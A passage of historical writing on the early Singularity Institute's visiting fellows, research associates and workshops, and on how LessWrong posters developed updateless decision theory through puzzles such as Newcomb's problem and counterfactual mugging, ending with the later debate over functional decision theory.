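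Some readers thought she was looking for recruits in the wrong place. One asked why the Institute drew on a "predominantly amateur talent pool" instead of Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American military's research agency. Yudkowsky answered that those places weren't "high-end enough". He wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads and other young superstars for his own team. He thought it was impossible to write a job advertisement for the skills he needed, and said LessWrong was "probably as close as it gets".

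A doctoral student who knew many olympiad contestants doubted that their skill at small problems would carry over to AI research, which also requires building up a body of work and guessing which directions will be fruitful. A former mathematics teacher made a similar objection to Salamon's 2010 call for people with "a tendency to win math competitions". In the teacher's experience, such students often tackled only problems they were confident they could solve. This was a good objection, since nobody in 2010 could be confident of solving any part of Friendly AI.

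### The shared house

To apply, people emailed Salamon a CV and a few sentences about why they were interested, and she decided whether to ask for more information. Successful applicants could come at any time of year, for up to three months. The 2009 call offered airfare, room and board but no further stipend. A visit therefore cost a student on holiday little, but it was expensive for anyone who had to give up a salary or pay rent at home.

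Fifteen LessWrong readers took part in the summer of 2009, in what Salamon called "a big house in Santa Clara" with whiteboards. Brandon Reinhart, a possible donor who studied the Institute's tax filings in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), describes the fellows as students in disciplines related to AI, but one was a software developer from Sweden. He attended for five weeks while on holiday from his job and described the visit in the comments on the December call.

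He had worried most that he wouldn't be talented enough, but he wrote afterwards that this hadn't been a problem. He worked on the website of the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, and on a forecasting site called The Uncertain Future. He also worked on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, read a great deal, played games and discussed unusual decision theories. He thought his advantages were a computer science background, a little industry experience and the ability to keep "hacking away at projects". Only some of the projects were finished when he left, and he didn't say which.

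Another participant from that summer had also doubted his ability to contribute. He was back at the house in December as a volunteer, mostly writing, and recommended the experience partly because he had learned more from living with people immersed in the subject than from following it online. He also praised the library, and its volunteer librarian soon posted a catalogue of the books and Wii games. Such accounts help show how participants spent their days, but they are probably too favourable, because fellows who had a bad summer had little reason to say so under a recruiting post.

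The Uncertain Future, a website, is the best-documented project the fellows helped to finish. Visitors entered their own probabilities for future events, and the software calculated what those estimates implied about the arrival of advanced AI. Work began in 2008, before the fellows scheme existed, and the summer fellows continued it. The site first appeared around October 2009. The Institute announced a beta version that December and released the code in February 2011. Salamon was still looking for people to edit and publicise the project after the summer fellows had left.

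### Papers, private lists and recruits

Reinhart reproduced the Institute's list of five papers and five talks by its fellows in 2009. The list includes both visiting fellows and salaried research fellows, but all five talks were by people with posts at the Institute. Salamon gave three, and Yudkowsky and Goertzel gave one each.

The papers are better evidence of what visitors contributed. Shulman wrote one on arms control and intelligence explosions, another with Henrik Jonsson on machine ethics and superintelligence, and a third with Tarleton on which version of consequentialism a moral machine might follow. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote a mathematical paper on whether an idealised AI's expected utility converges to a definite value. Salamon, Steve Rayhawk and three others argued that people should forecast AI with probability distributions instead of stories.

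Five papers were a respectable result for an organisation of this size, but Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of them. Four of the five went to conferences on computing and philosophy. Two of those four were presented in July, about a month after the scheme began, so work on them had probably started before it. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky told the Institute in February 2011 that its publications were in philosophy, which he thought had questionable relevance to building a safe AI.

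By then the fellows were working on models of friendliness, updateless decision theory (a theory of rational choice that had come out of LessWrong discussions) and ways of increasing human intelligence. They were also considering the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens, and what it implied about humanity's chances of colonising the stars.

Much of the fellows' and volunteers' work never reached the public. One fellow told LessWrong readers that he and others had lists of hundreds of problems related to Friendliness, which they hoped to turn into a research plan. They weren't publishing the lists, partly because they were unfinished and partly because outsiders might mistake them for the Institute's official work. He also mentioned security precautions, which one reader found absurd. A list of open questions seems unlikely to have helped anyone build a dangerous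 AI, and publishing it would have let forum members work on the questions too.

A former fellow replied that when he had pushed for this kind of work during his own stay, most people had thought they should leave Friendliness to Yudkowsky. Salamon's 2009 call had likewise offered research on "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". The Institute had started admitting people who would never have met the standard in the seed AI essay, but some of them still deferred to Yudkowsky, the one person who had met it.

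The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Running it all year would have taken more than a third of the Institute's estimated spending. Jasen Murray, who ran it, told GiveWell that it had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". The claim is plausible, though he had an interest in making it. The Swedish programmer returned to the house late in 2009 and looked for a software job in the Bay Area so that he could donate some of his pay and take part in more projects. By December he seemed to have found a job.

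Amy Willey Labenz started as an intern in September 2009 and two months later uncovered a theft of the Institute's money. The stolen amount would have paid for the fellows programme for almost eight months. The Institute hired her as chief compliance officer in December and promoted her to chief operating officer the following April.

The fellows programme in its existing form ended in March 2011. Its successor, Rationality Bootcamp, was due to run from June to mid-August. By September the Institute had a website for coordinating volunteers, who could once again help without moving to California.

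### From blogger to executive director

Luke Muehlhauser arrived just as the fellows programme was ending. He had been working in IT and writing a blog called Common Sense Atheism, mostly about the philosophy of religion. He had dismissed talk of the singularity as silly until he read the arguments of I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Chalmers. After that, he found it hard to care about anything except Friendly AI. The Institute accepted him as a visiting fellow and he quit his job, although he knew he couldn't go without a salary for long.

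He didn't have the skills of a seed AI programmer. While preparing a paper on Friendly AI, he downloaded every article he could find under about ten keywords, skimmed them all, then read the important ones closely. He told LessWrong readers that this was systematic hard work and volunteers with university library access could do much of it.

Muehlhauser began at the Institute as an intern in April 2011. He later wrote that he was uncomfortable asking people to donate because he could see the organisation from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". One of his first projects was a strategic plan, which he spent more than a hundred hours writing with everyone in the organisation. According to his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, it was the first plan in the Institute's eleven years. The board approved it, and the Institute hired him as a researcher. In November the Institute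 made him executive director, and within hours he asked LessWrong readers what they wanted to know about the organisation.

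## How forum posters built updateless decision theory

In 2009 and 2010, a few LessWrong posters publicly worked out updateless decision theory (UDT), a new theory of rational choice. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, did most of the work in his spare time. Vladimir Nesov contributed the puzzle that the theory had to solve, and Gary Drescher found a wider limitation by posing a problem that UDT couldn't handle. Salaried researchers at MIRI later built on the theory.

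Most of the puzzles involve someone who can predict what an agent will do. They look contrived when the agent is a person, but less so when it is an AI, because anyone with a copy of its code could run it to see how it would respond, and many copies might face the same decision at once.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and the predictor put $1 million in it if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The player knows all this, and the predictor can no longer change the contents.

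Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act it expects to cause the best outcome. The player's choice can't affect what is already in the boxes, so a CDT agent takes both and gets $1,000 more than the opaque box alone would have given. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent also treats its choice as evidence about what the boxes contain. People who take only the opaque box nearly always find $1 million in it, so an EDT agent takes only that box.

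The two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives the condition for an evidential decision theorist to take one box. The probability that the opaque box is empty must be higher if the player takes both boxes than if the player takes one, by more than the small prize divided by the large one, which here is 0.001. A predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, meets this condition.

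EDT has its own awkward case, the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so it seems that a smoker who follows EDT should quit, although quitting can't remove the lesion. The philosopher Brian Skyrms discussed a version of this in 1980, according to Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*.

Many LessWrong posters wanted a theory on which an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky had one, which he called timeless decision theory. In it, an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. He still hadn't published the theory in the summer of 2009, and one reader complained that people kept mentioning it "as though it refers to something real".

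### Counterfactual mugging

On 19 March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells a player that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would pay the $100 on tails.

The player gets nothing for paying, because the coin has already landed. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

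−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A player who had known about the game could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing to pay, but this player hears of it only after the toss. Nesov also ruled out two easy ways of justifying the payment. The player will never meet Omega again, and can't take comfort in parallel worlds where the coin landed the other way, because it lands tails in practically all of them.

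Nesov's puzzle is harder for one-boxers than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist takes one box because the choice is evidence about money that may still be there, but in Nesov's puzzle the player knows that no money is coming. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists both causal and evidential decision theorists as refusing to pay, and the answer under Yudkowsky's theory as undefined. That July, Yudkowsky linked to the puzzle from a post about problems his theory couldn't solve.

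*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) called the reaction the biggest hornet's nest its writer had seen on LessWrong. In the most persuasive argument for paying, readers were asked to imagine the other outcome, in which Omega tells them that they would have received $10,000 if they had been the kind of person who pays. Anyone who would regret that should want to be that kind of person, which means paying when the bad outcome arrives. Another commenter suggested a more familiar case, in which a neighbour spends $100 on a lottery ticket for someone who is out, with an even chance of winning $10,000. The ticket loses, and the neighbour asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him, but others pointed out that they also have to keep living next door to him.

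The best objection came from a reader who invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would *refuse* to pay Omega. With Nesov's sums, paying is then the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below about 33%. (A commenter got 31% because he made the prize ten times the payment, not a hundred.) The usual answer was that Nesov's player has met Omega and has no reason to believe in No-mega. That is sensible, but it means the player may use experience to judge which predictor exists and not how the coin landed. Nobody in the discussion gave a precise rule for which facts an agent should treat as settled, and the theory Dai published five months later left that to the agent's prior.

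### Dai's emails from 1999 to 2006

Dai had been thinking about related questions for ten years, mostly on his everything-list. The questions came from anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from their own existence and situation. On 21 January 1999 he posted a proposal for how to assign probabilities to being one observer rather than another. *Timeline of decision theory* describes it as an apparent precursor of UDT.

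*SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002) describes two copies of one person, A and B, who must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. A gets a good television for option 1 or a worse one for option 2, while B gets a stereo for option 1 or a good television for option 2. The person receives both copies' prizes. They would rather have the worse television than the stereo, but would rather have a good television and a stereo than two televisions.

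A copy that thinks it is equally likely to be A or B, and considers only the prize it is choosing, will pick option 2. If both copies do this, the person ends up with two televisions. Dai had earlier suggested that each copy should think of itself as both A and B at once, which leads both to choose option 1. In this email he dropped that suggestion and used game theory instead. If both copies choose option 1, neither can do better by switching alone, so they can settle on that option.

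Dai gave up the suggestion because of a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which the two prisoners have forgotten which of them they are. He objected that a prisoner who thought of himself as both would cooperate, "which contradicts our intuition". Two days after Dai's email, Hal Finney, another subscriber, wrote something that Dai later thought came close to timeless decision theory. Seven years later, Dai was defending a theory that seemed to him to explain why two agents who reason alike should cooperate. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarized that theory's central idea as "You're all your copies at once", which is nearly the same as the suggestion Dai had dropped.

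By March 2006, Dai had outlined a decision procedure. In *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (Dai, 2006), he treated an agent as a piece of mathematics embedded in larger pieces. The agent should identify the structure it corresponds to at that moment, find all the larger structures that contain it, and decide which of those it cares about. It should then work out what each of its options would do to each of those structures, and take the option whose overall consequences it likes best. Dai asked whether anybody disagreed that an AI should aim at this.

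Brent Meeker objected that the agent seemed to be both a mathematical structure and something outside it that cares and chooses. Dai answered that the structure itself does the caring and choosing. He argued that it can't skip the steps by deducing its decision in advance, because an AI that could predict its own decisions could also be built to do the opposite of whatever it predicted. Bruno Marchal thought the first step was impossible. Much of the remaining discussion was about whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence, which was how Dai had introduced the subject. Nobody took up the procedure as a theory of choice. LessWrong readers in 2009 were a better audience for it because they had spent months arguing about Omega.

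### The August 2009 post

Dai opens *Towards a New Decision Theory* (13 August 2009) by admitting that there is little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, and says he will therefore try to combine the forum's ideas with some of his own. The post doesn't use the name "updateless decision theory", which came later.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, has its own source code and an input X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output Y. The reader can't answer the question of how to choose Y by saying "run S", because the reader is trying to work out what S should be.

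Dai begins with what he calls logical consequences, which occur within mathematics. If the program S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with that input receives Y. Other programs may contain different code that always gives the same output as S, or the first bit of that output. The choice of Y also determines what happens in those programs, although they never call S. Logical consequences therefore account for predictors such as Omega, because Omega's model of an agent is code whose output depends on what the agent's own code does.

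Next he treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. An AI that is unsure which universe it is in has a list of candidate programs, P1, P2 and so on, and preferences about how they should run. For each possible output Y, it estimates the probability of every combination of execution histories, multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination, and adds up the results. It returns the output with the highest total. Tyrrell McAllister wrote this out formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011):

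EU<sub>X</sub>(Y) = Σ<sub>E</sub> M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Here E is a combination of histories, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would produce those histories if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

Dai called M the "mathematical intuition subroutine" and didn't say how it worked. No agent can deduce every consequence of its choice, so the theory needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements the agent can't prove. It also needs a way to translate human preferences about the world into preferences about programs. Dai left both as open problems.

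An ordinary Bayesian agent that sees tails sets the probability of heads to zero and renormalises the rest, but Dai's agent never does this. It can ignore a program that neither calls S with input X nor otherwise depends on S's output for X, because the agent's choice makes no difference there. In counterfactual mugging, the world where the agent wins depends on that output through Omega's prediction, so the agent still counts that world.

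He wrote this example as a short Python program in which the AI starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing if it loses the coin toss and $10,100 if it wins, an average of $5,050 with a perfect predictor. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Paying is still worthwhile when Omega is much less reliable. It costs only $50 on average, so the AI gains if paying raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

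The second example was meant to show that the theory preserves ordinary learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI must give the probability of red. It earns a logarithmic score, which rewards honest probabilities. The AI gets the best average score over all 10! possible orders of drawing if it gives the fraction of remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian would give the same probabilities, but Dai's agent reaches them without revising a belief, by choosing the response to each history that scores best on average.

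In the third example, Dai supposed that all mathematical structures physically exist, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed. The AI would then try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions. The missing subroutine would have to be very powerful for this to work.

Commenters soon found a problem involving cooperation. Suppose Omega asks two people to each design an AI, and the AIs then play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Designers who would defect themselves should build AIs that defect, even if this means adding an exception to a tidy algorithm. One commenter thought the rule might just be "do what my creator would want me to do", which another called "pass the buck" decision theory.

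Dai's explanation put some readers off. Nine months later, a newcomer wrote *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) because the small amount of mathematics seemed in danger of getting lost in "a lot of AI-noise". McAllister described his note as just a more pedantic version of what Dai had written. Both write-ups helped, because readers had to know exactly what the theory was before they could look for mistakes in it.

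### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai found a serious mistake himself. In February 2010, he posted a puzzle in which Omega copies a player and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Without communicating, each copy chooses A or B. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

A person can solve this easily, for example by deciding that copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B. The 2009 algorithm can't reliably find that solution, because copy 1 has to work out what its choosing A implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

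Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, sets its input aside at first and considers every complete mapping from inputs to outputs. This puzzle has four mappings. Two give both copies the same letter and earn nothing, and the other two earn $10 each. The agent picks one of the good mappings, and only then looks up the output for its own number. The other copy runs the same code and breaks the tie in the same way, so it picks the same mapping and they choose different letters. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the mapping f that maximises

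EU(f) = Σ<sub>E</sub> M(f, E) · U(E)

and, on receiving input X, returns f(X). M no longer depends on X, so nothing the agent observes can change which mapping is best. It chooses a policy using only its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything, and then follows it.

Dai had been assuming this without noticing. In the urn example, he had already talked about choosing a whole function from histories to predictions, although the algorithm he had defined chose one output at a time. The new version also takes far more computation. An agent with 30 possible inputs and two possible outputs has more than a billion mappings to compare, and an AI's memories and sensory data can take vastly more than 30 forms.

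One commenter disputed that the first version was broken and worked out values of M, the algorithm's mathematical intuition, for which it gets the right answer. With these values, copy 1 believes that choosing A will lead to the prize and choosing B won't, and copy 2 believes the reverse. Another commenter replied that this was cheating, because it amounted to choosing the strategies first and then calling them mathematical intuition. The first commenter had shown that a suitable M exists, but UDT1.1 is an improvement because it finds the solution without anyone having to build it in.

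Some readers just gave their own answer to the puzzle, and Dai complained that they were missing the point. He wanted an algorithm that could solve this problem and every other one it might face. He also concluded that if identical agents with identical goals couldn't coordinate by reasoning about logical correlations alone, agents with different goals probably couldn't reach a fair outcome that way either.

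### When a stronger reasoner does worse

In April 2010, Drescher sent a harder puzzle, "agent simulates predictor", to decision-theory-workshop, a private mailing list. He had published *Good and Real*, a book about the philosophy of choice, in 2006, and had proposed his own decision theory in a LessWrong comment a week after Dai's August post.

The puzzle is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't run the agent's code, but it can prove things about it. The agent can run the predictor's code, and does so to learn the prediction. The prediction now looks independent of the agent's choice, and whatever it is, taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000. So the agent takes both. The predictor can prove that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

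The agent that simulates the predictor gets $1,000. An agent too weak to do this would still regard the prediction as depending on its choice, so it would take one box. The predictor could prove that it would, and the weaker agent would get $1 million. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because it ran a simulation it could have skipped.

UDT was supposed to prevent this kind of loss. Dai's agent doesn't update on what it observes, but it does update on what it calculates, and here a calculation causes the same loss that seeing the coin causes in counterfactual mugging. A natural fix is to make the agent ignore some of its calculations, but it needs others to decide anything, and choosing which ones to ignore is very difficult.

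Slepnev, another regular poster on decision theory, published the puzzle on LessWrong in May 2011, with Drescher's permission. Readers raised several objections. One thought the puzzle contradicted itself, because the predictor seemed to foresee the agent's choice in one half of the argument and to ignore it in the other. Another pointed out that the puzzle didn't specify what happens if the predictor fails to find a proof. A third thought the predictor had an unfair advantage, because it could assume something about the agent that the agent wasn't allowed to assume about the predictor.

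The third objection raises a real difficulty. A commenter on a later analysis, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, explained that the agent's formal system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent could prove that taking one box would earn $0 but couldn't prove that it would earn $1 million.

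A reader who said they knew hardly any of the mathematics suggested taking one box while fully expecting it to be empty. The agent should probably behave this way, but nobody had a general algorithm that would make it do so.

### "A small clique"

When he posted the puzzle, Slepnev asked whether LessWrong could produce the insights needed for progress on such problems, or whether he and the others should "keep working as a small clique". He also mentioned that Dai had a tentative new theory that solved the puzzle, but joked that neither the margin nor his own brain had enough room for the explanation.

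One reader argued strongly for working in the open, because email was hard to follow and the clique was "barely active", sometimes going weeks or a month without a message. He accepted that public discussion would lower the average standard, but he expected more good contributions in total and thought that watching people work through a hard problem might inspire others to join. The one advantage he saw in a private list was that the Singularity Institute didn't run it. He suggested a separate section of the site for decision theory.

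Another reader had stayed on LessWrong because of Slepnev's posts on decision theory. This person hadn't studied mathematics seriously in decades, so they could follow fairly advanced theory but not extend it, and they had never commented before. Much of the audience was probably also interested but unable to help. Several objections to the puzzle came from people who had misunderstood it. But the question about missing proofs was a good one, and Slepnev only had to write a post to get it.

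The private list delayed publication. Drescher's puzzle took 13 months to reach LessWrong. Dai proposed another version of his theory, UDT2, to the list in 2011, but the earliest public accounts of the idea in *Timeline of decision theory* are a post by Slepnev in September 2013 and a comment by Dai in January 2014. The same timeline summarises the period from 2010 to 2012 as "more progress" and 2012 as "stagnation?". The list's secrecy may not have caused any stagnation, since the remaining problems were also much harder, but it kept people who saw only the forum from working on unpublished ideas.

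### Functional decision theory and the philosophers

MIRI staff took the idea into academic philosophy. In March 2017, MIRI announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Soares and Ben Levinstein, and in October Yudkowsky and Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory*. Dai describes functional decision theory (FDT) as MIRI's variant of UDT. An FDT agent considers what would happen under each possible output of its decision function, then takes the action with the best outcome.

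Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist, refereed the paper Yudkowsky and Soares submitted to a philosophy journal. He recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round of revision and the editors rejected it. He published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018).

Schwarz thought the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) was "insane" in the cases its supporters were proudest of. In one such case, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a situation again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom attract blackmail. Schwarz replied that this person is already being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid the blackmail. He admitted that the two sides' judgements clashed and that neither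 side could prove its own from neutral premises.

Schwarz also denied that FDT agents obviously do better. They face blackmail less often, but they do worse when they face it. He also imagined a man whose whole life goes worse because he follows FDT. The man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT tells him to have children, even though he exists whatever he decides. Schwarz thought it would be better to make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about. An agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission would refuse to pay even if it followed ordinary causal decision theory.

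His most damaging objection was that an FDT agent has to consider what would follow if a mathematical function had an output that it doesn't have. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the function actually leads to taking one box, then supposing that it leads to taking two implies that the opaque box is empty, and also that it holds $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as the main open question for their theory. It is closely related to the gap Dai left in August 2009, when he assumed a subroutine that could estimate the consequences of each choice. Hobbyists and professionals hadn't filled that gap in eight years of work, and a referee could reasonably ask for more than a promise to fill it.

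Schwarz also complained that the paper didn't mention similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, and that it contained mistakes about the theories it criticised. He denied that the editors had rejected it because its authors were outsiders. He noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he thought this one failed mainly because it wasn't clear and accurate enough. There is little reason to doubt him, since he had recommended revision rather than rejection.

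In January 2019, a commenter replied that nearly all the cases in which FDT agents do worse are logically impossible. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent who would refuse never receives a threat. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors throughout. He agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but didn't accept this as the test of a theory of rational choice. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them.

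In a well-known LessWrong reply, a user called dxu argued that the person being blackmailed can't assume they are real, because they might be the hypothetical version inside the blackmailer's prediction, and whether they pay determines which they are. Schwarz responded that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. This seems right for a human, but it is less clear for a program, since a predictor might run an exact copy of it, and the copy would have the same evidence of being real as the original.

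The disagreement over blackmail is about whether an agent should judge an act given its current situation or judge a policy as it would have before knowing that situation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the second view as cooperation with one's past self to make it easier to accept. This leaves the theory's advice unchanged and may appeal more to people who keep promises even when they become inconvenient. But someone in Schwarz's blackmail case would have to be persuaded to keep a promise that they would have made but never did.

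### Dai's doubts and the theory since

By 2023, Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), he wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track, and listed seven problems that as far as he knew nobody had solved. He suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting the work as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. He then withdrew this criticism as probably unfair, because he didn't think he had objected when MIRI sent him drafts to review.

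One of the seven problems is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and reason about which other programs are logically related to it. People can't do this, so it's unclear how they could follow the theory. Another is that people care especially about themselves, whereas UDT's utility function ranks whole worlds without marking anyone in them as "me". The list also includes the difficulty with Drescher's puzzle, since Dai still didn't know how to make an agent updateless about its own calculations.

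The most discussed problem involves a population in which most agents follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, in random pairs. The UDT agents cooperate, because most of their partners reason as they do, and the CDT agents defect. In Schwarz's version, each player serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that player goes free and the other serves ten. If one agent in ten follows CDT, a UDT agent can expect 1.9 years in prison and a CDT agent six months, so the CDT agents have no reason to switch to UDT.

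One commenter thought the CDT agents' advantage was just the general benefit of having people believe you are like them when you aren't. Another attributed it to the CDT agents being a minority. Dai pointed out that a few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain nothing, so the advantage has something to do with the theories and not just the numbers. This is embarrassing for UDT's supporters, who often argue from who ends up better off.

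A researcher in infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical approach to learning in environments too complex for the agent to model fully, answered that all seven problems reduced to questions already under study in that field. While working out the details, the researcher found that some of these claims were wrong and corrected them in the same thread. Dai was still comfortable calling most of the problems "wide open". He said he was generally sceptical of new ideas, and that this habit had failed him badly when the inventor of Bitcoin contacted him and he paid little attention.

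Supporters of the theory also disagree about whether to read it causally or evidentially. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that real agents could only approximate the ideal theory, and that no two would do so in quite the same way. On the usual causal reading, an agent's choice then has no logical effect on its partner's, so both defect. On an evidential reading, the correlation between the two agents can be enough for cooperation. Dai seems to have meant something evidential at first, and LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* describes it that way.

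Work on the theory continues on forums, where a new series of posts reworking it began in 2024 with *UDT1.01*. People were still linking to Dai's original post in March 2026. Abram Demski has developed the related idea that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. Demski notes in *Understanding Trust* that CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that expects to face the predictor would rather be the kind that takes one box.

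Academic writers now consider FDT worth answering, even if they don't necessarily accept it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls it an interesting alternative to CDT and EDT, but argues against it through a series of cases that leads from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. In one intermediate case, the lesion affects a person's decision rule rather than their desire to smoke. The paper argues that FDT should recommend smoking here, because other people's decisions don't matter to the smoker even if they share the smoker's decision function. It adds that if one-boxers' greater wealth counts against CDT in the paper's concrete version of Newcomb's problem, it counts equally against FDT.

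Researchers have also started to test the idea in working programs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested a learning agent on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent consistently chose the best policy at each level of accuracy. However, it had full information about the rewards, and the researchers had given it a model of the world in which predictions depend on policies, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would acquire such a model.

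*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the puzzles to measure how alike two language models are. The researchers gave pairs of models multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and its relatives. One question asks whether a woman about to face the predictor with both boxes transparent should buy and wear a sleep mask. The researchers then counted how often the two models' answers matched. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time.

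## Research associates and workshops

LessWrong posters had developed updateless decision theory without pay, and the Singularity Institute hoped to get more research in the same way. In its August 2011 plan, it proposed using the forum for "collaborative problem-solving", modeled on the earlier progress on decision theory. It also wanted to invite four to eight more research associates to work on AI, decision theory and related subjects.

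### Associates and their papers

The associates were unpaid, apart from possible help with conference travel. A LessWrong reader who asked whether associates got enough support to do research full time was told that the Institute would need more money for that. The scheme cost so little that the plan listed it among the things the Institute could expand even if donations didn't grow. The Institute would need another $500,000 a year to hire two more full-time researchers or run workshops.

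By July 2012, MIRI (2012) had recruited several more associates and about a dozen remote researchers. It advertised the remote researchers' work as a job. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists four more associates. Benya Fallenstein was a mathematics student in Vienna, Mihály Barasz worked at Google, Marcello Herreshoff was a Stanford mathematics graduate who had occasionally helped the Institute since 2007, and Bill Hibbard was by then an emeritus scientist at Wisconsin.

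The associates published about as much as the salaried researchers. The Institute counted only five peer-reviewed publications from 2000 to 2011, excluding the visiting fellows' 2009 conference papers. Yudkowsky wrote four, and Daniel Dewey, an associate, wrote the other. In 2012, four papers came from associates and four from salaried researchers. This may understate the associates' share, because Kaj Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of the four staff papers and the Institute hired him only late that year.

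Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. They argued that researchers should try to build machines that provably keep human-friendly values instead of debating what rights or moral standing machines should have. At AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence, Dewey presented a theorem about combining causal models with decision theory, and Hibbard had two papers.

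The scheme probably contributed little to Hibbard's papers, since the Institute announced him as an associate only that December. One of the papers, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", won the Institute's $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals for advanced AI, which had an entry deadline of 31 August. Hibbard won despite having argued against the theory of the Institute's founder on SL4 in 2003 and again in 2006.

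His proposal had changed a good deal by then. In 2003 he had wanted to reward an AI for making people happy and to have government inspectors check that developers complied. The 2012 paper is about the design of the AI itself, which would first only build a model of its environment from its observations, and then start pursuing goals. Such an AI would at least understand people before it had any reason to manipulate them, though its makers would still have to specify the right goals.

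Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest example of an associate who did theory alongside an unrelated job. She has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Tel Aviv University, and MIRI's *Our Team* lists her as a research associate and as an algorithm engineer at Epicycle Technologies. When she attended a MIRI workshop in May 2015, she was working for another company, Metaqube. She later won money in the AI Alignment Prize and, with Alexander Appel, developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning. Appel had also attended MIRI workshops, first as a student at the University of Nevada.

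### The workshops

The Institute held its first research workshop in November 2012. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Barasz and Paul Christiano, a Berkeley graduate student who was already an associate, spent a week on a single problem. The Institute mainly wanted to learn how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. It saw only a small chance of a significant result, but the participants produced one that they thought was enough for one to three papers.

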